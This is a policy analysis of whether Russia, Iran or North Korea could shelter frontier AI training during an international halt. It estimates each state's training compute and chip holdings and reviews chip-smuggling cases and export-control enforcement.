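China can only enforce a halt it has agreed to, and its talks with the United States are far from producing one. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to start a dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. When asked which guardrails they had discussed, Trump said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The Next Web reported that the summit ended without a signed framework.

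US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol that included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The AI Track's *Trump and Xi Discuss AI Guardrails as Nvidia Chip Exports Remain Unclear*. This bears on havens because a company fleeing a halt would be a non-state actor until a state took it in.

The September summit in Washington produced the most text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also records that Trump and Xi agreed Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. A similar statement about frontier training in Russia or North Korea would be the start of a joint policy on havens, but the two leaders have not made one.

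Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke reports that China's official account of the meeting had only one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control". Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Bessent then made a more definite claim. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, it covers only the use of AI in war,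 and doesn't limit training or bind other countries.

Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. *APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026) had listed Ukraine, Iran and AI as topics for the meeting. The joint declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts, and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI. But the leaders promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so the three governments that matter most to a Russian haven now have a forum where they could raise AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

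### Russia's bargain with its hackers

Russia already shelters people wanted abroad. For about two decades it has been home to many of the gangs behind ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Judging by their behaviour, the gangs follow an unwritten rule to leave Russian targets alone. Much of their software shuts itself down if a computer's keyboard or system language is Russian or that of a neighbouring country. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a hacker who stays at home and follows the rule has little to fear from a foreign warrant.

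The state could also ask for favours. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already under an international arrest notice, and the officers put him to work instead of arresting him. In 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, head of the gang Evil Corp, had worked directly for the FSB. Criminal hackers also did damage to Russia's rivals that the state could deny, and brought a steady flow of foreign money into the country, at no expense to the state.

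In May 2021 a ransomware gang's attack shut down the Colonial pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. President Biden raised ransomware with Putin in Geneva the following month. Little happened until 14 January 2022, when the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses at the request of the United States and detained 14 members of another gang, REvil. An American official said that one of the detainees was responsible for the pipeline attack.

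Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time and had just held security talks with the United States. The timing suggests that Russia made the arrests to show Washington what cooperation it could have if the talks went well. Six weeks later Russia invaded, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, largely over stolen payment-card data, and four of them were released in 2025 because they had already served their time.

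It is encouraging for an AI project that Russia kept the bargain for years despite heavy American complaints, but discouraging that it so easily offered up the people it was sheltering when it wanted something. Although they had done nothing new to Russia, giving them up had become more useful to it than protecting them.

An AI project would need much more from its host government than a ransomware gang does. Leaked chats from Conti, one of the largest gangs, show a payroll of up to about a hundred people, who needed only computers and an internet connection. Russia could shelter them by doing nothing. Even a slow frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, nearly $2 billion and as much electricity as a small city. A government would have to help import the chips and connect the site to the grid, so it could hardly claim afterwards that it hadn't known. The run would also cost money for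 years before producing anything to use or sell, while ransomware brings in money from the first successful attack.

A host that had paid for the project would be slower to give it up than Russia was to give up REvil, at least once training had started. Before then, if foreign governments could see the half-built data centre and feared it, the host could offer to stop work in exchange for concessions, much as North Korea did when it agreed to freeze its reactor in 1994. A government that wanted sanctions relief might therefore welcome an AI project that it never meant to finish.

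## What have the three states built so far?

A project that moved to Russia, Iran or North Korea would have to start with the chips and engineers already there, and a holdout would have only those. Of the three, only Russia has shown that it can train a large language model. Most of the evidence comes from Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled. Since November 2025, Sber has published the weights of its biggest models, with enough technical detail to estimate the compute used to train them.

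### How large are Russia's training runs?

Sber's first model on this scale was GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, whose release Hipolito (2025) reported in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*. It has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. According to Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the developers trained it from scratch. Some other Russian companies have instead adapted a Chinese model, which is cheaper.

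The compute estimate also depends on the number of training tokens, and sources differ on that number. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software directory listing, gives 14 trillion. *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, a page from the server rental company immers.cloud, gives more than 20 trillion. At 14 trillion tokens, the run took 6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 trillion, it took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

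Sber's own pages give a minimum but no total. The GigaChat 3 documentation and the model card for its successor, Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, both mention about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that AI models or other programs generated for training. Processing those once would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so by Sber's own numbers the run exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whichever total is right.

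The newest version, GigaChat 4, came out on 26 November 2026. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Sber raised its target for the main stage of training from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. The 11 trillion presumably refers to the previous version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute |
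|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion (36 billion) | 14 to 20 trillion | 3.0–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion (28 billion) | Probably about 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion (41 billion) | 20 trillion planned | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

If Sber met its target, GigaChat 4 took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and a quarter as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is about 1 per cent of the compute used for Grok 4, and 0.5 per cent of the 10^27 FLOP that outsiders guess for the largest models of 2026.

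It was also cheap by the standards of the leading laboratories. Three days before the launch, Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) cited experts' estimates that it cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, the final training run comes to about 3.4 million H100-hours, which a Western customer could rent for $5 million to $10 million. Experiments, data and salaries could explain the rest, and Sber probably pays more than that for its computing.

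The description "from scratch" fits the models' weights better than the ideas behind them. Sber calls the GigaChat 3 design "inspired by DeepSeek V3", and GigaChat 4 uses a method for handling long texts that DeepSeek developed. Foreign models may also have written the synthetic text, since Sber's pages do not name the models that produced it. Laboratories everywhere borrow published methods, and Sber has added some of its own, including a way to keep very large models stable during training. But if a treaty also restricted research into algorithms, a holdout that relies on other people's publications would have fewer of them to draw on.

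Outsiders can at least check the claim about the weights, because Sber released its two latest flagship models with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If Sber had started from another developer's model, the checkpoints would make that hard to hide.

### How far behind are the models?

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra to the public in early July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, compares it with China's DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests, two of which involve practical programming. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs from open-source software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 measures how well it completes tasks through a computer's command line.

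On SWE-bench Verified, the Russian model scored 42.6 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 44.8. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2, where they scored 13.5 and 29.2 per cent. Sber's previous flagship, from March, scored 8.6 and 9 per cent on the two benchmarks, so the company was improving quickly from a low base.

DeepSeek V3.2 was a weak model to compare against, however. It dated from 2025, and DeepSeek V4 was already available, since a version of it appears in another comparison on the same card. Sber also used the variant of V3.2 that answers without reasoning at length first. That choice was fair, because GigaChat 3.5 Ultra answers in the same way, but it makes GigaChat look closer to the frontier than it was. With reasoning switched on, V3.2 scored about 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's own tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9 per cent in November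 2025. By July 2026 the best models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were newer and stronger.

The same card suggests that Sber was weaker in the later stages of training than in the main one. A base model is what a developer has after the main stage, before teaching the model to follow instructions or use tools. On 11 tests of general knowledge and reasoning, Sber's base model averaged 72.3, against 71.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, and 71.5 for V3.2. These are mostly old tests that many models do well on, but the results suggest that Sber could match a good Chinese laboratory in the most expensive part of the work. It fell behind afterwards, particularly on long tasks with tools. Sber describes a form of reinforcement learning as the main addition to the later stages of training in this release, so it was probably still learning how to use the method at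 scale.

By November GigaChat had improved a great deal. Antipov, citing Sber's technical report, says GigaChat 4 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 71.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. He gives GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's scores on the same tests as 64.7 and 30.3 per cent, far above the figures on its July model card. The higher scores may belong to a reasoning version, since Sber used to keep separate models for quick answers and for reasoning. Sber may also have changed its testing method. If the later scores are the right baseline, GigaChat 4 improved on SWE-bench Verified by 16 percentage points rather than 38.

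On Terminal-Bench 2, GigaChat 4 scored higher than DeepSeek 4.1 (61.8 per cent), about the same as China's GLM-5.3 (71.7) and lower than France's Mistral 4 Large (77.8). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored only 23.9 per cent, against 43.4 for DeepSeek 4.1. Grok 4 had scored about 25 per cent without tools in July 2025. GigaChat 4 therefore seems to be about a year behind the leaders in fixing software and about 16 months behind in expert knowledge. Both estimates rest on Sber's own testing. They measure how long ago the leaders reached these scores, so they are weak evidence of how soon Sber could reach the leaders' present ones.

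Sber's press release, published by ITWeb as *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), places GigaChat 4 in the "leader group", but compares it only with Chinese models and Mistral's, not American ones. According to the release, GigaChat 4 can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one demonstration, it adapted a Mario game to run on a Mac using the cartridge file, without the source code. Sber would naturally choose demonstrations that went well, but this still suggests progress, since a year earlier it described GigaChat 3 as having only basic reasoning.

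The compute gap is harder to close than the gap in test scores. Even if training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it would be nearly five years before a training run of GigaChat 4's size could match a 10^27 FLOP run from 2026. Under a halt it would probably take longer, because most of the people who find such improvements would have stopped looking for them.

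### What does Russia train on?

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's earlier models, attributes the shortage of models built for Russian mainly to the computing power they require. Sber's model cards do not give the number or type of chips used for the newer models, but two details suggest the chips are fairly modern. According to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), an entry on a Russian leaderboard, the team used 32 H100s, which would ordinarily cost about $1 million, just to run the tests. According to the GigaChat 3.5 card, Sber also used 8-bit numbers at every stage of training. The H100 has circuits for this kind of 8-bit arithmetic, but its predecessor, the A100, does not.

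Nvidia stopped selling to Russia before it began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so Sber's H100s must have come through intermediaries, unless they are outside Russia.

The best public inventory of Russian AI hardware is the November 2021 edition of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It included three machines from the internet company Yandex (Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov), with about 3,800 A100s in total. Sber had two, Christofari Neo with about 800 A100s and the older Christofari with 1,200 V100s, from the generation before. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and a V100 about an eighth. Together, the five machines amount to around 1,600 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them at Yandex.

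Yandex showed early on that it could use such hardware. In 2022 it released YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model it had trained on 800 A100s in 65 days.

GigaChat 4 would need about the same number, 1,600 H100s, for a 90-day training run. Sber could not have used the five machines for this, because most of them belong to a competitor and they are in different places. Sber's own two machines, equivalent to about 400 H100s, would have needed nearly a year to train just GigaChat 4. Yet Sber released that model less than five months after GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

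Sber's two new flagship models of 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much compute it has. Their final training runs total about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 530 H100s a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of Sber's research compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, Sber needs between 2,300 and 5,600 H100-equivalents for research, or half as many if it gets the full benefit of 8-bit numbers. It needs more chips to serve its users.

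A total of 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents seems a reasonable guess for the whole country, including Yandex's machines and some allowance for other companies, universities and the military. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since outsiders don't know how many grey-market chips Russia is running. But even 10,000 would be less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

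One owner with 10,000 H100-equivalents in one hall could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, which would be within a factor of five of Grok 4's training compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take eight years, or four with 8-bit numbers. In practice, the chips differ in type and have several owners. A government could order the owners to pool them, but it would have to build a suitable site and take the chips from the banks, search engines and factories that now use them.

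Russia's national AI strategy, which President Putin revised in February 2024, aims to raise the total power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030. The target seems to refer to 64-bit operations, because the 2022 figure matches the combined results of the seven Russian machines then on the TOP500 list, which measures performance at that precision. Scientific simulations need 64-bit precision, but AI training does not. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer reached one exaflop on the TOP500 test in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If the target instead refers to 16-bit operations, only about 1,000 H100s would meet it.

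So the goal probably amounts to around 24,000 H100-equivalents. That is fewer than the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and about 2 per cent of what Colossus 2 in Memphis already has. The total would also include every listed supercomputer in Russia, even those used for weather forecasting. Officials might be tempted to switch to a measure that makes the goal easier to reach. Moscow State University advertised its 2023 machine at 400 "AI petaflops", although it has only about a hundred accelerators. By that measure, 250 accelerators would reach an exaflop.

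### Iran's promised GPU farm

Iran's plans are more modest, and the government has said little about what it has installed. In Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, said that Iran had obtained the equipment for a national site of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. He promised that all of them would be online by late September, apparently of 2025, but warned of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". The plan also included a national AI platform and an AI assistant.

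The government showed a prototype of the platform in March 2025. It is unclear whether the farm opened, how many chips it has, or how much of it survived the war with the United States. Afshin gave neither the number of chips nor their type. "Procured" may mean anything from a signed contract to delivered chips, and the difference is large for a country that has to buy through intermediaries.

Afshin cited two signs of Iran's progress: its rise from 33rd to 30th place in the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading scientific journals, and free AI courses for about two million students. These are signs of an educated workforce, but a country can publish many good AI papers without training a large model. The Persian models that Iranian teams have released are small or based on foreign ones. Dorna, for example, adapts an 8-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta.

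Iran's older hardware would be little help in developing frontier AI. Simorgh, the supercomputer that Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran opened in 2021, ran at 0.56 petaflops, while Yandex's Chervonenkis reached 21.5 petaflops the same year.

Even in wartime, Iran could easily afford the 320 or so H100s needed to break the draft treaty's ban. But its engineers have yet to show they can keep such a cluster working on one model for three months. Sber's progress since 2025 suggests they could learn, though Sber had been running AI supercomputers since 2019.

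### What North Korea has and what it uses

In November 2025, a South Korean study of AI research in North Korea attracted attention because it found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia chips despite sanctions. Press accounts called the chip an "RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. Someone probably swapped two digits of "RTX 2070", a 2018 gaming graphics card.

If so, the finding is evidence of a leak in the sanctions but not of a serious training programme. An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, one-tenth as much as an H100, and trains models at roughly one-thirtieth of the speed. Holding the weights of GigaChat 4 in 8-bit form would take about 90 such cards. A training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take around 10,000, and more in practice because they exchange data more slowly than H100s. The numbers would differ for other gaming cards with similar names,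 but the conclusion would be the same.

Reports of this kind can easily become exaggerated as people repeat them. OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft*, an AI-generated summary of press articles, links the banned chips to $172.5 million in cryptocurrency thefts in November 2025. Thieves might well use AI to write convincing messages or fake an identity, but they can do both by running other people's models on an ordinary computer or using them over the internet.

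38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, a review from an American research programme on North Korea, mostly describes this second kind of activity. North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs abroad under false names use language models to write their CVs. In interviews, some feed the live subtitles into a model and read out its answers. Hackers use models to write malicious code and polish phishing emails. According to the review, North Korea often prefers "the path of least resistance over original development", for example by reusing programs from the code-sharing site GitHub with few changes. The review names no large model that North Korea has trained at home.

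North Korea shows a few signs of greater ambition. According to 38 North, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence agency, has set up an AI unit called Research Center 227 near the universities that train the country's programmers. Some North Korean IT workers also look for jobs specifically at AI companies, where they can gain experience that no laboratory in Pyongyang can offer and sometimes access to a company's code. In one case, a worker interviewed with an AI company and on the same day received interest from about 20 others, all for jobs in AI development. The case comes from a single investigator's unpublished notes, so it shows that the method exists but not how often it succeeds.

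These people are North Korea's main asset as a haven. They have learned to work with modern AI tools under difficult conditions, and the state can assign them to any project. But training a model on thousands of chips is a different skill, and they have had no cluster that large at home to practise on. The nuclear programme is a poor guide to how soon that could change, because North Korea mined and enriched its own uranium but has no factory that could make a modern AI chip.

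The table compares the three states with the draft treaty's ban and with the frontier of 2026.

| Host state | Largest known training run | Compared with the draft ban (10^24 FLOP) | Compared with the 2026 frontier (about 10^27 FLOP) | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat 4, about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Five times above | About 200 times below | Perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, divided among several owners |
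| Iran | No large run known; small or adapted Persian models | No sign of a run this size; would take about 320 H100s for 90 days | More than 1,000 times below | National GPU farm promised; number of chips and present state unknown |
| North Korea | None known | No sign of a run this size; would take about 10,000 gaming cards for 90 days | More than 1,000 times below | Reports of gaming cards; no large cluster known |

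## Can smuggled chips add up to a frontier cluster?

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but its chips still get there. During a halt, a haven would need 32,000 H100s even for a slow training run of 10^27 FLOP lasting about two and a half years, and 320,000 to finish the run in 90 days. Smugglers have probably brought more than 320,000 chips into China. The largest known purchase for Russia was probably around 8,000 chips, and there are hardly any figures for Iran and North Korea.

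### How many chips have reached Russia?

*Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports the newest count, which MOT, the investigative team of the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, published on 5 December 2026. MOT's journalists examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products to Russian buyers, worth at least $108 million in total.

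Chinese sellers were prominent, but others were in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that most of the hardware was already under US or EU sanctions when it shipped, and that nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on sanctions lists. One of two Finnish intermediaries supplied a St Petersburg company that is under EU sanctions. Its chief executive now faces charges of violating sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

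At $31,000 each, $108 million would buy about 3,500 H100s. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, in under three months. Yle's total must cover fewer H100s than this, because Nvidia also sells gaming cards, network equipment and small computers for robots. Ukraine's military intelligence found one of these computers in a Russian cruise missile.

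But Yle's total is clearly a minimum for the whole trade. According to TechSpot, an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers over five months in 2024 for about $300 million, nearly three times what Yle found for the whole war. According to trade records, 998 of the servers contained H100s, and the exports were legal under Indian rules. The servers cost about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one with eight H100s, so the shipments probably included about 8,000 of the chips. Yle may have missed sales like these because the customs forms named the maker of the server, not the maker of the chips inside.

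These servers alone would account for most of the 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents guessed earlier for all of Russia. If nearly all of them stayed in the country, Russia's total is probably at or above the top of that range.

TAdviser, a Russian IT research firm, put Russia's 2025 market for accelerators at a much larger 62.7 billion roubles, or about $780 million, which would buy some 25,000 H100s. This is a very generous upper bound, because the best-selling card was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that costs about $300 and has a tenth of the H100's memory.

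The two totals differ so much mainly because they cover different goods at different prices. Yle added up the shipments of Nvidia products it found in customs records. TAdviser estimated what buyers in Russia spent, which would include middlemen's margins and spending on many cards that nobody would use to train a large model. Still, cheap cards can make up most of the units sold but little of the spending, so TAdviser's total could also include several thousand data-centre chips.

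Spending is a poor guide to computing power. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported in July 2026 that the country's server market had grown by 30 per cent to 180 billion roubles because memory and storage had become more expensive, while the number of servers stayed the same. In November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* said Russian companies were suffering a real "microchip hunger".

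Trade statistics also suggest a shortage. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN data, republished by To Vima, found that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 per cent of them, up from 22 per cent in 2021. Analysts say Russia can buy chips through China or its Central Asian neighbours, but Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now living in London, told the newspaper that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

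The 84 per cent figure probably overstates the decline. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so such figures depend largely on what its trading partners report and can easily miss chips shipped inside servers or under false labels. The Indian servers reached Russia in the same year.

### A hundred chips for Moscow State University

The best-documented Russian purchase is MSU-270, a supercomputer that Moscow State University opened in September 2023. T-invariant's *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by an independent Russian science outlet, traced it to two government contracts worth 2.8 billion roubles, each with a single bidder. The paperwork listed the parts under a brand not found on the world market, but their specifications matched Nvidia products. The supplier was a Hong Kong trading company.

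T-invariant put the project's cost at $25 million to $28 million. The Insider later gave at least $37.4 million, apparently for the same contracts at a different exchange rate. The speed the university advertised corresponds to about a hundred H100s at their fastest setting. The project therefore cost between $250,000 and $370,000 per chip, including servers, network, storage and cooling. Epoch AI's cost model for a large data centre gives about $57,000 per chip.

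Sanctions probably explain only part of that difference. A small machine's fixed costs are spread over few chips, and a contractor without competitors can charge more even without sanctions. Experts interviewed by T-invariant declined to estimate how much of the money the middlemen kept. Multiplying the price by 320 would therefore not give a sound estimate of what a frontier site would cost. The size of the purchase is more informative. Russia's best-known university, with federal funding and a project close to the president's family, got about one three-hundredth of the chips needed for the slow run.

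Newer chips have reached Russia since then. In February 2026 the server maker YADRO announced that its machines supported Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and that it had tested up to four H200s in one server (www1.ru, 2026). Delta Computers, another Russian company, has a server that supports the H200. Both companies probably think their customers have some chance of getting the chips, but testing requires only a handful, so it isn't evidence of a large supply.

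### How smugglers supplied China

China is a useful comparison because it shows what a much larger and richer buyer has managed under similar controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

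Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each probably handled. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to suggest that the order of magnitude is right, though both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

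Earlier estimates by other groups support the same conclusion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. His estimate and part of Epoch AI's built on the think tank's model, so the three estimates are not independent.

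Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers supplied China with about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, they delivered enough compute for the slow frontier run every three and a half weeks.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that the company had knowingly broken export controls.

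The table lists some known cases, including failed attempts. Most of the details on China come from Epoch AI and from court cases described in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

| Case | Destination | Chips | Value | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | China | About 80,000, half of them newer B200s | $2.5 billion | Prosecutors charged a co-founder, who pleaded not guilty; unclear how many arrived |
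| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | China | About 50,000 not found at its sites | $1.7 billion | Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling; the US Justice Department is investigating |
| Indian pharmaceutical company | Russia | Probably about 8,000 H100s | $300 million | Legal in India |
| Hao Global | China | 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered; 1,776 believed to have arrived | $160 million for the full order | Plea agreement |
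| Front company in Florida | China | 400 A100s | Not stated | Police stopped two further attempts involving H100s and H200s |
| Three American brokers | China | 750 servers, then another 500 | $170 million for the first order | Both purchases failed, the first because of a seller's checks |
| MSU-270 | Russia | About 100 | $25 million to $37 million | In use |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Both involve companies in South-East Asia that could place enormous orders because they looked like ordinary cloud providers. The small dealers whom journalists met in China seem to supply a modest part of the total. Russia's known purchases don't resemble either case. Russia's largest supplier was a drug company, and most of the others appear in Yle's records only once.

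Dealers also have an easier time in China, where it is legal to sell chips that American rules restrict. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 such dealers in 2024. Russian buyers often get what is left in this market after richer customers in China have bought.

This dependence can quickly lead to a shortage. RBC-Ukraine summarises an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into a network of shell companies that sent H100s and H200s through China to Russia. When a scandal at Nvidia disrupted the supply, the Chinese intermediaries ran low on stock and urgently tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because it feared prosecution. The account relies on one channel's reporting, but it is consistent with the trade figures.

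Even in China, smuggled chips are spread among many owners. According to Tom's Hardware, six unnamed sources told The Information that DeepSeek had used "several thousand" smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia called the claim far-fetched. At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year, for $1.7 million. A national total of 660,000 chips therefore does not mean that anyone could have put even a tenth of them in one building.

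### Iran and North Korea

Nobody has published a count like Yle's for Iran or North Korea, and the public evidence consists of little more than Iran's promised GPU farm and North Korea's gaming cards.

That is weak evidence that larger purchases have not happened, because small ones are easy to miss. The 320 H100s needed to break the draft treaty's ban in 90 days would fit in 40 servers. One dealer in China told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so an order for Iran would not have stood out by its size. At $50,000 a chip, 320 chips would cost $16 million, which either government could afford.

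The slow frontier run would take 4,000 servers, more than three times as many as the Indian company sent to Russia. Iran or North Korea probably couldn't buy that many through small dealers without someone noticing.

### What limits the size of a smuggled cluster?

Price is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The Wire China reports that Hao Global's owner admitted in a plea agreement to agreeing to buy more than 7,000 chips for around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. Two brokers in Epoch AI's list sold chips in China for about $50,000 each. Epoch AI thinks grey-market prices may be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. The head of a company that monitors the trade told Gerut that "the money is just too good."

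At $50,000 each, the 32,000 chips for a slow run would cost $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion. Russia plans to spend 700 billion roubles, or nearly $9 billion, on its "Data Economy" programme by 2030, according to T-invariant. The chips would cost almost a fifth of that, which would be painful during a war but possible. The 320,000 chips for a 90-day run would cost $16 billion, more than the programme's entire budget.

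Getting chips that work well together is harder. In a large training run, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, so a cluster with equal numbers of H100s and A100s would waste much of the H100s' capacity unless engineers divided the work very carefully. The average seller in Yle's records supplied less than $360,000 worth of Nvidia goods, about the price of one good server. A buyer who accumulates chips this way will end up with several generations, in servers of different designs. They would be useful for small experiments or for running finished models, but much less useful for one large training run.

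The Indian shipments, by contrast, were almost a thousand servers of one make with the same type of chip, which is close to what a training team would order for itself. Any serious attempt to supply a haven would probably look more like this than like trade through the 300 sellers Yle reported.

The network joining the chips also has to be fast and uniform. Nvidia is a leading maker of this equipment too, but a haven has more alternatives for it than for the chips. T-invariant identified the cables and modules in MSU-270 as Nvidia's and the switches, which direct data between the servers, as Huawei's. A Chinese switch can replace an American one more easily than a Chinese processor can replace an H100, because the training software depends much less on the switch. But connecting a hundred chips this way is far simpler than connecting 32,000.

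A haven would also have to get the cluster working without the manufacturer's support. Sergey Abramov, a Russian supercomputer specialist, told T-invariant that before the war his developers sometimes spent days in close contact with a manufacturer's engineers to solve one problem. He called getting a serious chip through unofficial imports "half a job". An engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told the same outlet that a buyer without support gets a working machine but loses 20 to 30 per cent of its performance. At that rate, a haven would need between 40,000 and 46,000 H100s to do the work of 32,000.

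Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress this difficulty. Its spokesperson told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because the company does not service diverted systems. Sber trained GigaChat 4 without the support that Western customers get, which suggests that a capable team can cope at a smaller scale. Its engineers may have recovered much of the lost performance, or bought more chips. But problems that a team can fix by hand on 2,000 chips happen much more often on 32,000, and replacement parts must come from the same unreliable suppliers.

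Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million sale of 2,400 chips in China was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. The three American brokers in the table failed because sellers became suspicious, well before any arrest. These checks are imperfect, as the Supermicro case suggests, but they force smugglers to choose between many small purchases and a few conspicuous ones.

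The US government is also spending more on enforcement. Congress gave an extra $44 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. Gerut quotes a lawyer who expects cases connected with China to remain the top priority, so the increase may affect sales to Russia less than sales to China.

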